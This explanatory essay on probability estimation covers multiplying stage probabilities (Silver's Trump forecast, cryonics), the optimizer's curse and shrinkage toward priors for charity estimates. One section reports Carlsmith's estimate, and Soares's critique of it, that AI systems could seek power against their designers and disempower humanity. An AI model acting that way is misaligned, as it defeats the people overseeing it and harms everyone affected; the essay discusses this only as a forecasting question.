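Across 49 panels, averaging the experts' single guesses gave a mean error of 1,472 times the true value. The median of their combined distributions gave a mean error of 3.8 times, or 2.2 times when experts who had done well on test questions got more weight. The measure exaggerates this gap because, like any score based on differences, it penalises high guesses far more than low ones. One huge guess can also dominate an ordinary average, so the geometric mean of the single guesses would be a fairer comparison with the combined distributions.

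### Trump's six stages

People also multiply probabilities, and the usual error there is in the other direction. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. He assumed a 50% chance at each, in a passage that HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reprints. That gives 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

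Yudkowsky used this as an example of what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Somebody lists the stages that an event has to pass through, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a tiny number. Yudkowsky thinks this goes wrong in three ways:

- The probability of each stage should assume that all the earlier ones have already happened, and people don't adjust it enough.
- There may be other routes to the same outcome, so that some stages aren't necessary.
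- People avoid probabilities close to 100%, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets, where people bet on events, put the chance at 74%.

A simple model shows how a 50% chance at every stage can be compatible with that. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage with a probability of 90%, and an 80% chance that the candidate is weak and passes each with a probability of 40%. Before the race starts, the chance of passing any particular stage is

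0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

But each success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong, so the later stages become easier to predict. The stage names in this table are Silver's, as listed in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*.

| Stage | Ignoring earlier stages | If the candidate passed all earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | 50% | 50% |
| Heightened scrutiny | 50% | 58% |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | 50% | 68% |
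| Winnowing | 50% | 77% |
| Delegate accumulation | 50% | 83% |
| Endgame | 50% | 87% |
| All six | 1.6% | 11% |

The correct answer in this model is seven times the simple product. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 72%. The inputs are invented, so the close match with the betting markets is not evidence about Trump in particular.

According to Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016), Silver's own figures rose from 2% in August to 5%, 6%, 7% and then 12% or 13% in early January, and none came from a statistical model. In a post-mortem quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low but 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate.

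One nomination can't show that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things do happen. Arbital concedes this but says the clearer mistake was to imply that a candidate who had passed four stages would still face even odds at each of the other two. The sixth stage was hardly a separate hurdle either, because Trump had enough delegates by then and there was no fight at the convention.

### Is it really a fallacy?

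Yudkowsky advises people never to reason in this way. His worst example is Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that doctors will one day revive people who were frozen after death. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities did assume that the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he had left out other routes to success because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. Friends had mostly convinced him that cryonics was promising, but he became much more sceptical when he wrote the steps down.

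Kaufman adds in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that two failures don't discredit a method. He says businesses do fairly well when they estimate in stages how many people will buy something. For instance, if 10% of visitors to a website look at a product, 20% of those put it in their basket and half of those pay, 1% of visitors will buy it. Such estimates work because the business can count how many people go from each stage to the next, but nobody has such counts for cryonics.

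One reader who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. This is only one person's recollection, but it counts against a complete ban on the practice.

*The multi-stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (Van Gelder, 2016) discusses the claim that people also make the opposite mistake, failing to multiply through a chain of independent events. A plan that needs ten independent steps to succeed, each with a 90% chance, sounds safe but has only a 35% chance of working. Someone who stops multiplying to avoid Silver's error will be far too confident in plans like that.

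### Six premises about AI

The same dispute arose over a well-known estimate of the risk from artificial intelligence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of a series of premises, estimating each one on the assumption that the previous premises are true.

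| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building advanced AI that plans and understands power will be possible and affordable | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe will be much harder than making something unsafe that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some systems will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
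| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on it, because low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022, his estimate had risen above 10%.

Slightly cautious estimates compound when they are multiplied like this. If each of the first five probabilities were ten percentage points higher, the final probability would be 12%.

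Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the answer depended too much on the format, in which the probabilities of several steps are multiplied. If people try to sound reasonably uncertain, they give each step about 50%, so *n* steps produce roughly 1 in 2ⁿ. Three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%, and Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between them. Soares put the risk at 77% or more.

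Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by also giving a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. But he had tried to make the two versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence. He had also restated the argument in terms of survival. Soares replied that this didn't help, because humanity still survived in that version if any one premise failed. He thought a fairer test would be to list things that must all go right. For example, if survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a careful research culture (60%), it looks only 22.5% likely.

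Carlsmith found the example helpful but objected that humanity might well survive without all three. He answered that some claims do require several things to happen, so the number of steps should match the claim. If one underlying cause would make several steps likely together, it should be a premise of its own. For Trump, that premise might have been that he was an unusually effective campaigner. Carlsmith also accepted that his fourth and fifth premises might be more closely linked than his numbers suggested.

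His answer is the better guide to method, but it doesn't settle who was right about the risk. Soares's estimate fell from 77% with three steps to about 69% with six, and he took this as a sign that he was making the same mistake. That drop is much smaller than his disagreement with Carlsmith, which was mostly about AI.

A chain of probabilities is sound if every stage is necessary and each probability assumes that all the earlier stages happened. Before estimating the fifth stage, it helps to imagine reading that the first four have happened and to ask what that would imply about the world. If there are other routes to the outcome, the estimator must add their probabilities, counting any overlap only once. Otherwise the product is only a lower bound, as Carlsmith said of his own estimate.

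### Why the best option disappoints

Suppose a foundation compares ten equally good projects and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Each estimate is typically off by a factor of 3. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so the chosen project's estimate will be about 3^1.54, or 5.4, times its true value.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect. It doesn't require any bias in the individual estimates, because choosing the highest one favours whichever has the largest error in its favour. It gets worse with more options and with rougher estimates:

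| Number of equal options | Errors of a factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 35 |
| 30 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 110 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 16 | 320 |

The curse is weaker when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with estimates that had a standard deviation of 1. When the options were equal, the chosen one was worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. When their true values were one unit apart, the average shortfall was 0.54, and the best option had the highest estimate 73% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. As the options' true values move apart, the curse fades much more slowly than the original paper reported.

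The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the chosen option's value is overestimated, though the choice itself may still be sound. When the ten projects are equal, picking any of them does no harm unless the foundation promises its donors five times the real benefit, or pays for a project that would be worth doing only if the inflated estimate were correct. Gelman agrees with a reader that the mathematics resembles the *winner's curse* in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated its costs.

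But the choice itself can be wrong when some estimates are much rougher than others. A comment on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* gives an example from charity. Donors are far less sure of the value of AI safety research than of the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash, so a very high estimate for the research may mainly reflect its larger error.

### Pulling estimates towards what is usual

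Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, meaning what one would expect before seeing the estimate. Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommended much the same for charities in 2011. A rough calculation that makes a charity look extraordinary should only slightly change a donor's belief that it is ordinary, and a careful calculation should change it more.

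If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the correction is

adjusted estimate = typical value × (estimate ÷ typical value)^w

with w = p² ÷ (p² + e²). Here p is the spread of true values among charities and e is the spread of the error, both on the logarithmic scale. If the estimate is perfect, e is 0, w is 1 and nothing changes. The rougher the estimate, the closer w is to 0 and the closer the result is to a typical charity.

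The next table compares two invented charities. A typical charity has a value of 1.

| | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 100 | 5 |
| Typical error of the estimate | Factor of 10 | Factor of 2 |
| Adjusted, if charities typically vary by a factor of 3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Adjusted, if they typically vary by a factor of 10 | 10 | 4.4 |

Charity A looked 20 times better than B, but the better choice depends on how much charities typically vary. It is B if they vary by a factor of 3 and A if they vary by a factor of 10.

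The main objection to the remedy is that the ranking depends on how much charities really differ, which often nobody has measured. Critics say that precise priors are unrealistic for poorly understood causes, and that giving every kind of uncertainty a probability is a mistake. The formula also needs the size of the error, which people usually underestimate, so they will tend to correct too little. But if a few charities really are hundreds of times better than the rest, a bell-curve prior will pull their estimates down too far.

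Some people would go further than the formula. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a 2026 post by the blogger titotal, quotes a passage on *cluster thinking*, which gives a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. With the formula, a larger estimate still gives a larger result. At charity A's level of error and with the narrower prior, an estimate of 100,000 shrinks to 8.5 and an estimate of 10 to 1.5. Ignoring the difference between estimates protects people from absurd numbers, but it would also make them miss a real difference.

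The evidence for the remedy is strongest when people repeatedly make the same kind of choice. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it on experiments at Meta. That version reduced the bias more than existing methods did, and its ranges contained the true value more reliably, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. A company that runs many similar experiments can learn from them how much the true effects vary, which a donor comparing unrelated causes usually can't.

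Someone with no such record can still estimate the chosen option again from different facts, because the selection inflates only the estimates used to make the choice. If the foundation's chosen project first looked five times as good as the rest, and a new estimate with independent errors puts it level with them, the foundation should believe the new estimate.
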